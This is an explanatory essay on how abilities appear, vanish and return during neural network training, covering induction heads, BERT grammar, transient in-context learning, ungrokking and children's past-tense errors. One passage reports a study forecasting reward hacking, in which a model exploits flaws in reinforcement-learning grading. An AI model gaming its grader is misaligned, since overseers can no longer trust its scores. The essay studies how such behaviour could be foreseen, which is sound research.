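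In an ordinary transformer this takes two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, adds to each token some information about the token before it, so C carries the information that it came after B. At the second B, the other head, called an induction head, attends to the token that came after the earlier B, which is C, and raises the probability that C comes next. The rule works for any tokens, even random ones, so the sequence doesn't need to have appeared in training.

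Copying of this kind is a simple form of in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt without changing the parameters. To measure in-context learning in general, Olsson and colleagues subtracted the model's loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th. If the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4, meaning that the extra context reduced the loss by 0.4.

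The gap between the models' loss near the start of a text and their loss late in it was below 0.15 until they had seen roughly 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, which means the models typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window. For large models, this window came only 1–2% of the way through training, and the change appeared as a small bump on the overall loss curve.

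Even that bump is an average of improvements and declines. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing the name "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the current token with a "key" for each earlier token. In their "smeared key" design, each head can blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

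new key = s × (key of this token) + (1 − s) × (key of the previous token)

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. The blend does the job of the previous-token head, so an induction head can now form in a single layer. If induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, one-layer models should now improve too, and deeper models might improve sooner. Both happened. Ordinary one-layer models never develop much in-context learning, so the one-layer result is strong evidence for a causal link in small models. In the smallest models, which had only attention layers, removing the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning.

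The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for them and did not test those models with the induction heads removed. They also note that the models may be learning a general ability to combine layers at this stage, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

The flat score after the jump can also hide progress. It stays near 0.4 for the rest of training, but the loss at token 50 keeps falling, so the loss at token 500 must be falling by about the same amount. The mechanism can change too. Barez and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that some induction heads later turned into a different kind of head, and that this second kind came to dominate learning from examples in the prompt.

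It is less clear how sudden the change is inside the model. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held parts of a network's activity fixed throughout training and found three smaller circuits that have to work together before an induction head forms. According to Barez and colleagues, many heads in these experiments improved gradually, but their combined effect was abrupt.

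### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found that internal grammatical structure formed before grammatical ability in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical links, such as the one between the words in "ugly nests". Chen and colleagues measured how accurately the heads picked out these links at each checkpoint. They also tested the model's grammar on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs like those Evanson and colleagues used, where guessing scores 50%.

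In all three training runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention heads began to focus on grammatical links at the start of this drop, and BLiMP accuracy began to climb soon after. The transitions remained under continuous metrics, so a pass-or-fail cut-off did not create them.

To find out whether the grammar ability depended on the attention heads, Chen and colleagues trained more models with an extra term in the training objective that penalised or rewarded attention to grammatical links. These were the results after 100,000 steps:

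| Attention to grammatical links | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP | GLUE (language tasks after fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar, but the results support a somewhat weaker claim. The penalised models still scored well above 50%, and they were worse at predicting words in general, so some of their trouble with grammar may be a side effect of broader damage. The researchers also say that the model eventually finds other ways to handle some of the grammar.

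The table also shows that a measure of internal structure does not measure ability. Extra attention to grammatical links did not improve BLiMP scores and hurt the model's performance elsewhere. The structure was a useful sign that the ability was about to appear, but across ordinary runs with different random seeds, its strength did not correlate with the model's abilities.

Factual knowledge may follow a similar course. Barez and colleagues describe work by Zucchet and colleagues (2025) in which circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's knowledge was on a plateau, just before its performance improved rapidly.

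### Breakthroughs under a smooth loss curve

The loss curve changed visibly when induction heads formed and when BERT learned grammar, but most changes are too small to see there. If a model learns 100 skills, each one suddenly but at a different time, and each lowers the average loss by 0.01, the curve will look like a smooth slope.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find these changes without deciding beforehand which skills to look for. It splits the loss in two ways. The first is to follow each example separately instead of averaging over all of them. The second is to split each example's loss by the direction in which the parameters moved. With millions of parameters there are millions of possible directions, so POLCA uses a few dozen in which the loss curves most sharply. For one direction,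 the calculation is approximately:

change in the example's loss = (slope of its loss in that direction) × (distance the parameters moved in that direction)

The full method adds a correction for curvature. If movement in one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.3 and movement in another raises it by 0.3, the example's ordinary loss curve stays flat, but POLCA shows both changes. A clustering program then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, on the assumption that those examples depend on the same skill.

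Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the output digits by ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the position of the digit (units, tens and so on). None isolated carrying, in which a 1 passes to the next column. At most 51% of the digits in any of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best group. After step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, 36% of POLCA's groups still had a breakthrough, while none of the ordinary-loss groups did.

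The difference between the two methods on carrying is probably somewhat inflated. Each percentage is for the best group that method found, and POLCA had many more chances to find a good one because it forms separate groups for every direction.

The method also worked on English. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, one group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Such groups are harder to verify than carrying, because Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the final labels by reading examples. POLCA also needs very frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and the researchers have tried it only on small models.

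### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a model's current solution is, without reference to any particular skill. Imagine changing the parameters slightly in every possible way and keeping only the changes that raise the loss by less than some small amount ε. The LLC, written λ, describes how quickly the volume V of acceptable changes shrinks as ε gets smaller:

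V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

In a model with a single parameter w, whose best value is 0, a loss of w² stays below ε as long as w is within √ε of zero, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near zero and λ is ¼. When ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the acceptable range shrinks by a factor of 100 in the first case and only 10 in the second. In a model with many parameters, each one that affects the loss as w² does adds ½ to λ, and one that has no effect adds nothing. A low LLC therefore means that the model's current behaviour depends on relatively few of its parameters.

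Researchers estimate the LLC by sampling parameter values around a checkpoint. Strictly, the definition applies only at a local minimum of the loss, and a mid-training checkpoint usually isn't at one.

Hoogland and colleagues (2025), whose work Barez and colleagues describe, found that the trend in the LLC changed at the same points in training as other recognisable events, such as attention heads specialising. Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated a version of the LLC for each attention head in a two-layer model. Heads with similar functions had similarly shaped curves, which led the researchers to a previously undescribed circuit that stores common sequences of tokens, including sequences with gaps between the tokens.

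The LLC can reveal a change that nobody knew to look for, which restricted loss cannot do. It doesn't show what the model has learned, however, so someone still has to investigate. The versions for single attention heads take a lot of compute to calculate, and researchers have used them only on toy models.

### Measures designed with hindsight

In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) hopes that developers will one day watch training for the precursors of unsafe behaviour and step in before it develops. That would require measures that work before the outcome is known. Barez and colleagues object that nearly all the evidence is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism, design a measure to fit it, and apply that measure to earlier checkpoints.

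To calculate restricted loss at epoch 2,000, an evaluator would need to know that the model will end up using frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues learned from the finished network. They say they cannot predict when the jump will come. POLCA in its present form also needs the completed run, because it takes its directions from checkpoints throughout training and discards the directions that did not reduce the loss. Barez and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

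Retrospective studies also tend to look at runs in which the ability appeared. Suppose a measure rises before the jump in all 20 runs studied. It might be a reliable warning, or it might rise in every run, whether or not a jump follows. Researchers can only tell which by also looking at runs in which the ability did not appear.

Some researchers have worked on real forecasts. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length. Doubling the length should therefore roughly quadruple the time, though they derived this for a minimal task and a modified transformer. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Abahana and colleagues of reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks in reinforcement learning by exploiting flaws in the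 grading. About 82% of the time, a statistical model using signals such as the diversity of the model's outputs could tell a case that was heading for reward hacking from one that wasn't. Barez and colleagues still consider the forecasting of safety-relevant abilities underdeveloped.

### A forecast made in advance

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a 2026 preprint, gives the most direct answer to the retrospective objection. In it, Gunner Howe predicted when induction would appear in individual training runs from the formation of a previous-token head, which has to exist before an induction head can work.

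Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The order in which the models formed previous-token heads matched the order in which they acquired induction almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the heads formed a median of 975 steps earlier. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, after the jump had already begun. Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire induction, because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer, and none of them triggered a false alarm.

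Howe then fixed the rule publicly before training new models, a step that retrospective studies leave out. Howe predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was right for all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and for 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. The six new runs that could not acquire induction produced no false alarms.

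Howe then looked for cases where the rule fails and found two. First, in a language where attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all 10 runs that could not acquire induction. These false alarms stopped when the rule also required an early improvement in copying. Second, halving the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, made the gap between alarm and induction 2.27 times as long, so a fixed waiting time no longer worked.

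A proportional rule fitted better. It predicts that induction will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, so for an alarm at step 5,000 it would predict induction between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The rule was right for all five runs in a new test, but five runs are very few, and a rule that was right only 60% of the time would have about an 8% chance of doing as well.

Forecasts of grokking were less reliable. In 466 runs, some methods gave thousands of steps' warning under normal conditions but none when Howe changed how training controlled the size of the parameters. One method seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning but produced false alarms on new runs. On one set of tasks, no method could keep false alarms to 5%, because models that never generalised showed more signs of progress than successful models did before their jump. A measure like restricted loss could therefore track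 progress accurately in a successful run without reliably predicting which runs will succeed.

These results show that a forecast made in advance is possible in at least one case, though independent replication would make them more convincing. The models were tiny, and Howe knew what to watch for because Olsson and colleagues had explained induction heads four years earlier. The same order of events appears in saved checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, but these suites have only one run per configuration, so researchers can't use them to test whether the rule predicts differences between runs. For most abilities that worry developers, such as carrying out a cyberattack, researchers have not identified a mechanism whose early parts they could monitor.

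## Abilities that appear and then disappear

A model can lose an ability during training while the numbers developers usually watch keep improving. The best-studied case is in-context learning, which small transformers can learn and then lose after much more training on the same data.

### Using the prompt or using memory

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on pictures of 1,600 handwritten characters, with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence contained eight labeled pictures and then a ninth, whose label the model had to give. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth.

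The model could find the answer in two ways. It could look for the matching character in the prompt and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Or it could memorise the labels and ignore the prompt, because each character kept the same label throughout training. Researchers call this in-weights learning, since the knowledge is in the model's parameters, or weights. Both methods give the right answer on the training data, so researchers can't tell from training accuracy which one the model is using.

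Singh and colleagues therefore tested in-context learning and in-weights learning separately. In the in-context test, the prompt shows four drawings of each of two characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random, and the model must label a ninth drawing. It never saw those labels with those characters in training, so it can't answer from memory, and guessing scores 50%. In the in-weights test, the labels are the ones used in training, but the ninth drawing's character doesn't appear among the earlier examples, so the model has to remember its label. Guessing is right once in 1,600 attempts.

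The score for in-context learning rose and then faded, while the score for in-weights learning slowly climbed. Training accuracy was 100% and the training loss kept falling. The same thing happened with both random seeds, with deeper and shallower models, and when the researchers replaced the pictures with word representations from Meta's LLaMA models.

Stephanie Chan and colleagues had used the same set-up in 2022 but stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so their curve showed no sign that the ability was temporary. Most of the 2023 runs lasted up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long. The 2022 group did see in-context learning fade when some training prompts lacked the right character, but the model needed memory to answer those prompts. The 2023 result is more surprising because in-context learning was always enough to answer.

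### The method that takes over

Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside a smaller model to find out what had replaced in-context learning. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* describes a transformer made up only of two layers of attention heads. Each prompt gave the model two labelled pictures of characters and then a third to label, from a set of 12,800 characters.

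The replacement relied on both memory and the prompt. The model had memorised which label belongs to which character, but could use this knowledge only to choose among the labels in the prompt. The researchers call this hybrid "context-constrained in-weights learning". When the right label was in the prompt, attached to a picture of a different character, the model picked it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When the right label was missing, the model did barely better than chance, even at the end of training.

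To see which method was dominant, the researchers swapped labels in the test prompt. Suppose character X always has label 24 in training and character Y has 25. The prompt labels X as 25 and Y as 24, then asks about X. A model using in-context learning answers 25, and one using the hybrid method answers 24. Early in training the model followed the prompt, and by the end it always gave the answer from training. The two methods coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. An evaluator who tested a single checkpoint from that period would have found both abilities and no sign that one was disappearing.

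The methods also share components. In-context learning here depends on induction heads in the second layer working with previous-token heads in the first. During the switch, the second layer hardly changes. The first-layer heads start attending to the current token instead of the previous one, and the second layer then picks out the label the model has memorised for the character. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, every checkpoint after the initial flat stretch behaved much as it had with its original second layer.

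This sharing helps to explain why in-context learning appears at all if the model later drops it. The researchers trained another model on data that only in-context learning could solve, with labels that changed from prompt to prompt, and it got stuck on a long plateau. When they gave it the second layer of a model that had finished learning the hybrid method, it learned quickly, so the hybrid method had made in-context learning easier to acquire.

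The hybrid method helps in-context learning appear only for part of training. In a further experiment, the researchers took second layers from a model trained purely on the hybrid method. These layers worked only if that model had seen between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. Once the hybrid method had fully formed, in-context learning did not appear, even when the researchers switched to data that allowed it.

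### Why training replaces a method that works

Training changes the parameters in whatever way lowers the loss. It does not preserve any particular method of getting the answer. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn".

A model that is always right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. If one method gives the right label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.999, both are 100% accurate, but the first has a loss of 0.010 and the second has a loss of 0.001. With enough training, this small difference may determine which method the model ends up using.

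In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested where the difference might come from. To copy a label from the prompt, the model has to find the matching picture with its attention heads, and these always give some weight to the other tokens, so the match is never perfect. Memorised labels don't have this problem. The 2025 follow-up put the idea into a simple mathematical model, which is roughly:

loss = (in-context error + μ) × (hybrid error) + α × (overlap)

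Here μ is the small disadvantage of in-context learning, and the overlap is above zero whenever parts unique to each method are present at the same time. Suppose both errors start at 1 and μ is 0.1. In-context learning has fewer parts to learn, so it forms first, and the loss falls from 1.1 to about 0.1. The loss can reach zero only if the model completes the hybrid method and removes the parts that only in-context learning uses. If μ were 0, the loss would reach zero as soon as in-context learning formed, and there would be no pressure to replace it.

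The researchers built this model to reproduce what they had seen, so its good match with the transformer's curves is weak evidence. But it also predicted that in-context learning would last if it no longer had a disadvantage. To test this, they put the exact picture the transformer had to label into the prompt, instead of another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer transformer. It also showed no sign of decline in the 12-layer set-up from 2023, although in the ordinary 12-layer run it had only partly faded by the time they stopped. Finding an identical picture is easier than recognising a new drawing, so the ability that survived may be narrower than the one that disappeared.

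*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, a 2025 paper on similar effects in a different task, summarises another explanation. Under this explanation, in-context learning is at first more accurate than memory for rare classes, but memory becomes more accurate as the model sees more examples of each class. This would explain why in-context learning fades more slowly when there are more classes and the model sees each one less often.

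### Changes that preserve in-context learning

Apart from the identical pictures, these are the main changes that Singh and colleagues tried in 2023:

| Change to training | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| Penalty on large parameters | No decline during the run at moderate strength; decline returns if the penalty is too strong |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More drawings of each character | Higher peak up to a point, but faster decline |
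| Some characters much more common than others | Much later peak and slow decline; with extreme imbalance, the ability never forms |
| Wider model | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Deeper model | No consistent effect |

Most of these remedies only delay the loss. The penalty on large parameters, a form of regularisation similar to weight decay, was the most reliable, but models trained with it memorised little or nothing. The only effective way the researchers knew of to get a model with both abilities was to stop training at the right time.

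Their experiments with weight decay also gave some evidence that the two methods compete. In-context learning still faded when they applied the penalty only to the attention layers, but it lasted longer when they applied the penalty to other layers, where earlier research suggests that models store memorised information.

### Ungrokking

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer a reason why weight decay might favour in-context learning. In grokking, weight decay favours the general method over memorised answers because the general method needs smaller parameters. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* adds that this advantage depends on the amount of training data, because memorisation needs larger parameters with every added example and the general method does not.

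Suppose, for illustration, that the general method requires 20 units and memorisation requires 0.02 units per example. Memorising 5,000 examples then requires 100 units, more than the general method, while memorising 500 requires only 10. The two methods require the same amount at 1,000 examples, the critical dataset size. A model that has learned the general method should therefore go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset smaller than this. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal, which they call ungrokking, before they looked for it.

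"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" describes a one-layer transformer that was trained on all the sums in addition modulo 113 until it scored 100%, then trained further on only some of them. Test accuracy stayed high if enough sums were kept, but collapsed to almost zero below a critical number. The researchers had predicted this collapse, and also that the strength of the weight decay would make almost no difference to the final accuracy. They found similar results on other tasks. Models usually forget things because they are training on something new, but here the researchers had only removed examples.

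Near the critical size, the outcome is less clear-cut. Of 200 models trained from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, at least six ended with middling test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before reaching full accuracy, so a developer who stopped early would have published a middling score for a model that could still reach full accuracy with more training.

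Varma and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the same mechanism explains why in-context learning, which is also a general method, lasts under weight decay. They don't expect such sharp reversals in realistic models, which combine many methods that differ widely in efficiency. Reversals can also happen without a smaller dataset. Li and Sreedhar's small model lost its pronoun rule while the evidence for the rule was still in its training data.

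### Fit to human reading times

Language models also lose the ability to predict how long people will look at each word in a text, which nobody trains them to do. Psychologists usually make these predictions from surprisal, the model's loss on the word, because people tend to spend longer on surprising words.

In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) tracked this across eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read 10 stories and 10 people who read 67 newspaper editorials. At each checkpoint, they measured how much the model's surprisal improved a statistical prediction of those times that already used simple features such as word length.

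For most of the models, the fit was best after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. It then got worse, although the models kept getting better at predicting the next word. The nearest saved checkpoints are at 512 and 2,000 steps, so the timing of the peak is approximate. Model size made no clear difference at the peak, but by the end of training, larger models had a worse fit. The checkpoints suggest that the amount of training data is mainly responsible, though someone who tested only the finished models would probably blame their size.

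Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that a model's fit to human reading data does not always peak at 2 billion training tokens. When they trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, the fit peaked at very different points. In three of four sets of reading data, the peak came at about the time that specialised attention heads formed, including induction heads and the grammatical heads that Chen and colleagues had studied. When Aoyama and Wilcox discouraged these heads from forming, the fit usually declined less, though the results varied between datasets.

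The heads may not cause the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox also switched off individual heads in trained models and, after correcting for multiple comparisons, found no reliable link between a head's specialisation and its effect on the fit. The decline also began in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads.

Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, while the brain's response to its meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after they first see it. Their eyes have often moved on before they have fully understood the context, so reading time may depend mostly on how common a word is and which word or two came before it. Language models learn these simple patterns early in training. They then learn to use more of the context, which makes their predictions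 more accurate but less like the patterns that seem to guide the eye.

Michaelov and Levy tested this on three model families and two sets of reading data. The closer a model's surprisal was to simple two-word statistics, the better it predicted how long people first looked at a word, with a correlation of 0.97 or higher in every case. This fits the timing of the peak well, though it doesn't prove that the simple patterns control reading time. Michaelov and Levy also point out that better language models better predict some other measures of how people process language. The models have therefore become worse at predicting reading times without becoming less human-like in every respect.

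### Evidence from larger language models

Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, and noted in 2023 that nobody had documented one losing in-context learning. Their transformers saw the same characters repeatedly, which made memorisation unusually effective. Ordinary text has an enormous variety of words and topics, most of them rare. Variety and rarity both delayed the loss in their experiments, so a large model might take far longer to lose the ability, or never lose it. They worry that a gradual loss could go unnoticed in small models trained on very large amounts of data, which is a growing practice.

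Memorisation also has to be possible before it can replace in-context learning. In one task from *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), each prompt had its own rule for assigning labels. Training included about 410 million rules, far too many for the model to memorise.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect in-context learning to develop. If texts differ in ways that only their earlier parts reveal, a model has to adapt to the context to predict the next token well. This suggests that in-context learning should last as long as the training text requires it. Olsson and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the benefit their models got from extra context stayed roughly constant after induction heads had formed. But that benefit is a broad measure of how well a model uses context. The 2023 test measures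 whether a model can accept new labels for familiar characters, and a model could lose that ability while still using context well in general.

The evidence from larger models shows narrower declines in ability. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia fell below chance on a test of tracking who did what in a sentence, then recovered. Its loss on ordinary text fell without interruption, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000.

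*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) followed Qwen2.5-7B while its developers extended the length of text it could handle from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The model soon got better at finding information in long documents, but steadily worse at citing its sources and at declining to answer when the information was missing. It had not yet had post-training, which might restore both skills, so the lower scores don't show that it had lost the underlying capability.

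Fine-tuning provides the closest parallel to the small transformers. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) argues that models learn to pay less attention to text the user supplies because many fine-tuning examples don't require it. If a model learned the answer in pre-training, it can get the example right without using the text. The paper proposes finding the examples for which that particular model needs the text and marking them with an extra indicator during fine-tuning. Users can then add the same indicator to a prompt when they want the model to rely on their text.

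*Contrast Matters* (2026) found a similar effect in models trained with worked examples in the prompt. Models trained with random examples gained little from a relevant example later, while models trained only with examples that resembled the task did worse when no close example was available. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples during training avoided both problems in translation, writing database queries and converting sentences into formal representations of their meaning.

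## Abilities that fall and later return

When a child who said "went" at two says "goed" at three, psychologists usually take the apparent decline as a sign of progress. Adults don't say "goed", so the child can't have copied it. The child has noticed that English verbs normally form the past tense with "-ed" and has applied the pattern to a verb that doesn't follow it, an error called overregularisation.

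Tests with invented verbs show the gain. When an experimenter describes a man who likes to "rick" and asks what he did yesterday, children readily answer "ricked", a word they have never heard. A child who makes errors like "goed" has therefore gained an ability that works for thousands of verbs, but sometimes misapplies it to about 180 irregular ones. A test of only irregular verbs would record these mistakes but not the new ability.

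Children who start saying "comed" don't stop saying "came". Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, describe a boy called Abe who used both within the same short story. They propose that children memorize irregular forms and also have a rule for adding "-ed". Remembering "came" blocks the rule, but young children sometimes fail to recall it, so they apply the rule and say "comed". Adults do the same with verbs they hardly know. Most would guess that the past tense of the old verb "shend" is "shended", but it is "shent". The errors fade as the child hears "came" more often, which fits the finding that children make fewer errors on the irregular forms their parents use most.

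### How deep the dip is

Marcus and colleagues examined 11,514 past-tense uses of irregular verbs by 69 children, looking for the stage, often described in textbooks, at which "goed" replaces "went". Among the 25 children with their own transcripts, the median rate of such errors was 2.5%. The published version, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), covers 83 children and gives the same median. Abe, the most extreme case, made the error 23% of the time.

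A low average error rate could still include a short period of very low accuracy. A child who made no errors for 28 months and then got 96% wrong for one month would average only 3.3%. Marcus and colleagues therefore looked at the worst month for each of the four children they followed most closely. The error rates were 6% for Adam, 12% for Sarah, 21% for Eve and 50% for Abe, so even in these months the wrong form never clearly outnumbered the right one.

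They also checked whether performance had fallen at all, because a small early sample may contain no errors by luck. If a child's error rate is always p, the chance that the first n uses are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Adam got 424 right before his first error, and with his overall error rate of 1.7%, the chance of that is 0.0006. For Sarah, who got 253 right, it is 0.0004. Eve got only eight right before her first error, so her result was inconclusive, as were those of two other children.

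The formula assumes that each use is independent of the last, but young children often repeat themselves. If every three uses counted as one, the chance would rise to about 8% for Adam and 7% for Sarah. The early fall is likely for these two children, but less certain than it appears from the original figures.

Whether the curve dips also depends on what counts as a mistake. Marcus and colleagues left out sentences like "Yesterday I come", where the child doesn't mark the past tense. Suppose a child talks about the past ten times, using six unmarked verbs and four correct irregular ones. A year later, the child uses nine correct forms and one "comed". Accuracy falls from 100% to 90% if unmarked verbs are left out, but rises from 40% to 90% if they count as errors. The narrower measure is right for studying how children choose between "came" and "comed", but a drop in it doesn't show that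 the child's use of the past tense got worse overall.

Michael Maratsos argued in *More overregularizations after all* (2000) that the low averages understate the dip, because a few very common verbs dominate them. Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004) report Maratsos's figures for Adam in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*. The error rate was 54% on the 22 of Adam's 53 irregular verbs that appeared fewer than 10 times in his transcripts.

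The same study recorded another boy, Brian, for 330 hours, capturing 8–10% of what he said, compared with the usual 1–2% in such research. His overall error rate was 7.8%, but it reached 43.5% in one group of recordings shortly before he turned three. The groups averaged only about 27 irregular past-tense forms each, so the height of that peak is uncertain. Together, the studies suggest that accuracy dips slightly across most of what children say, and more sharply on rarer verbs and over short periods.

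The test itself can make the dip larger. Experimenters who ask children to complete a sentence usually say the basic verb first ("This girl knows how to swing. Yesterday she..."), and in one such experiment five- and six-year-olds overregularised 49% of the time. Hearing "swing" probably makes "swinged" easier to produce. In Abe's ordinary conversations, an adult used the basic verb just before 10.4% of his errors, but only 4.4% of his correct uses of the same verbs.

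### A network that said "gived"

Many researchers took overregularisation as proof that children learn explicit rules. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) showed that a simple neural network could make the same errors without explicit rules. The network had 460 input units for the sounds of the basic verb, 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, and an adjustable connection between every input and every output. After each attempt, training adjusted the connections to bring the output closer to the correct form.

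Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on 10 common verbs for 10 passes. Eight were irregular, such as "give" and "go", and the network learned them fairly well. They then added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and continued for another 190 passes. From about pass 11 to pass 30, forms like "gived" were stronger in the network's output than "gave". After that, the correct forms recovered. Performance on the regular verbs did not dip.

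The network got worse at irregular verbs for a time because all the verbs shared the same connections. Training on hundreds of regular verbs strengthened the connections that produce "-ed", which overwhelmed what the network had learned about a handful of irregular ones. Further training then adjusted the connections until the network could handle both kinds of verb.

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince argued that this explanation was wrong for children. The share of regular verbs in the network's training had jumped from 20% to 80% just before its errors began. Pinker and Prince found no such jump in vocabulary lists for three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah. About half of each child's verbs were regular before, during and after the time the errors first appeared. Children's vocabulary does grow in a burst, but usually at around 18 months, more than a year before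 the errors begin. Rumelhart and McClelland had acknowledged that their training schedule made the change more abrupt than it is for children, and they reported only one training run.

Later evidence on children is mixed. Marcus and colleagues found no link between overregularisation and increases in the number or share of regular verbs. In the denser recordings of Brian, the timing and rate of his errors did seem linked to the balance of regular and irregular words he used. One possible reason for the disagreement is that sparse samples miss rare verbs, many of which are regular.

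Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained networks without abruptly changing the vocabulary and also reported U-shaped learning. Marcus and colleagues replied that most of these learning curves started well below 100% and rose with small dips. That is a much weaker pattern than a long period of correct use followed by errors.

The wider argument, over whether the mind has separate systems for rules and exceptions, continued for decades. McClelland and Patterson argued that children acquire the regular past tense gradually, as a single network would, rather than suddenly, as if they had discovered a rule. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back after 25 years and concluded that it was unclear who had won. The 1986 network established the narrower point that a change in the training data can produce a dip and a recovery in a performance curve even when the learner's way of learning never changes.

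### Dips as models get bigger

Language models' scores can follow a similar curve as the models get larger. In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Ian McKenzie and colleagues described the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one, called Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and must say whether taking it was a good decision. If someone accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $5, the decision was bad even if the person won. Larger models tended to answer based on the bet's result.

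*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, then tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had also reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect.

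Wei and colleagues explain the U shape with a "distractor task", an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor task is to check whether the person won. The smallest models can do neither task and guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task, which gives the wrong answer, while the largest can ignore it and do the real one.

A simple formula shows how this produces a dip. Suppose there are two options, and the distractor always points to the wrong one. A model does the real task on a share r of questions, does the distractor task on a share d, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then:

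accuracy = ½ + (r − d)/2

These are invented values for three models:

| Model | Real task (r) | Distractor task (d) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.1 | 85% |

The medium model scores 25%, half the small model's score, although it is better at both tasks. A model that had lost an ability would guess and score 50%. To score reliably below that, it must be using the question to pick the wrong answer. The negated question about heat that smaller models got wrong in Wu and Lo's study has the same structure.

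The distractor explanation fits the six U-shaped tasks, but it doesn't predict how big a model has to be before its score recovers, so a forecaster couldn't have used it to identify in advance which of the 11 tasks would turn upwards. Part of the decline also depended on the prompt, since Wei and colleagues found that including a worked example or asking the model to reason step by step reduced it further. PaLM dates from 2022, so its results are weak evidence of how today's models would do on the four tasks where scores were still falling.

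### Dips within a training run

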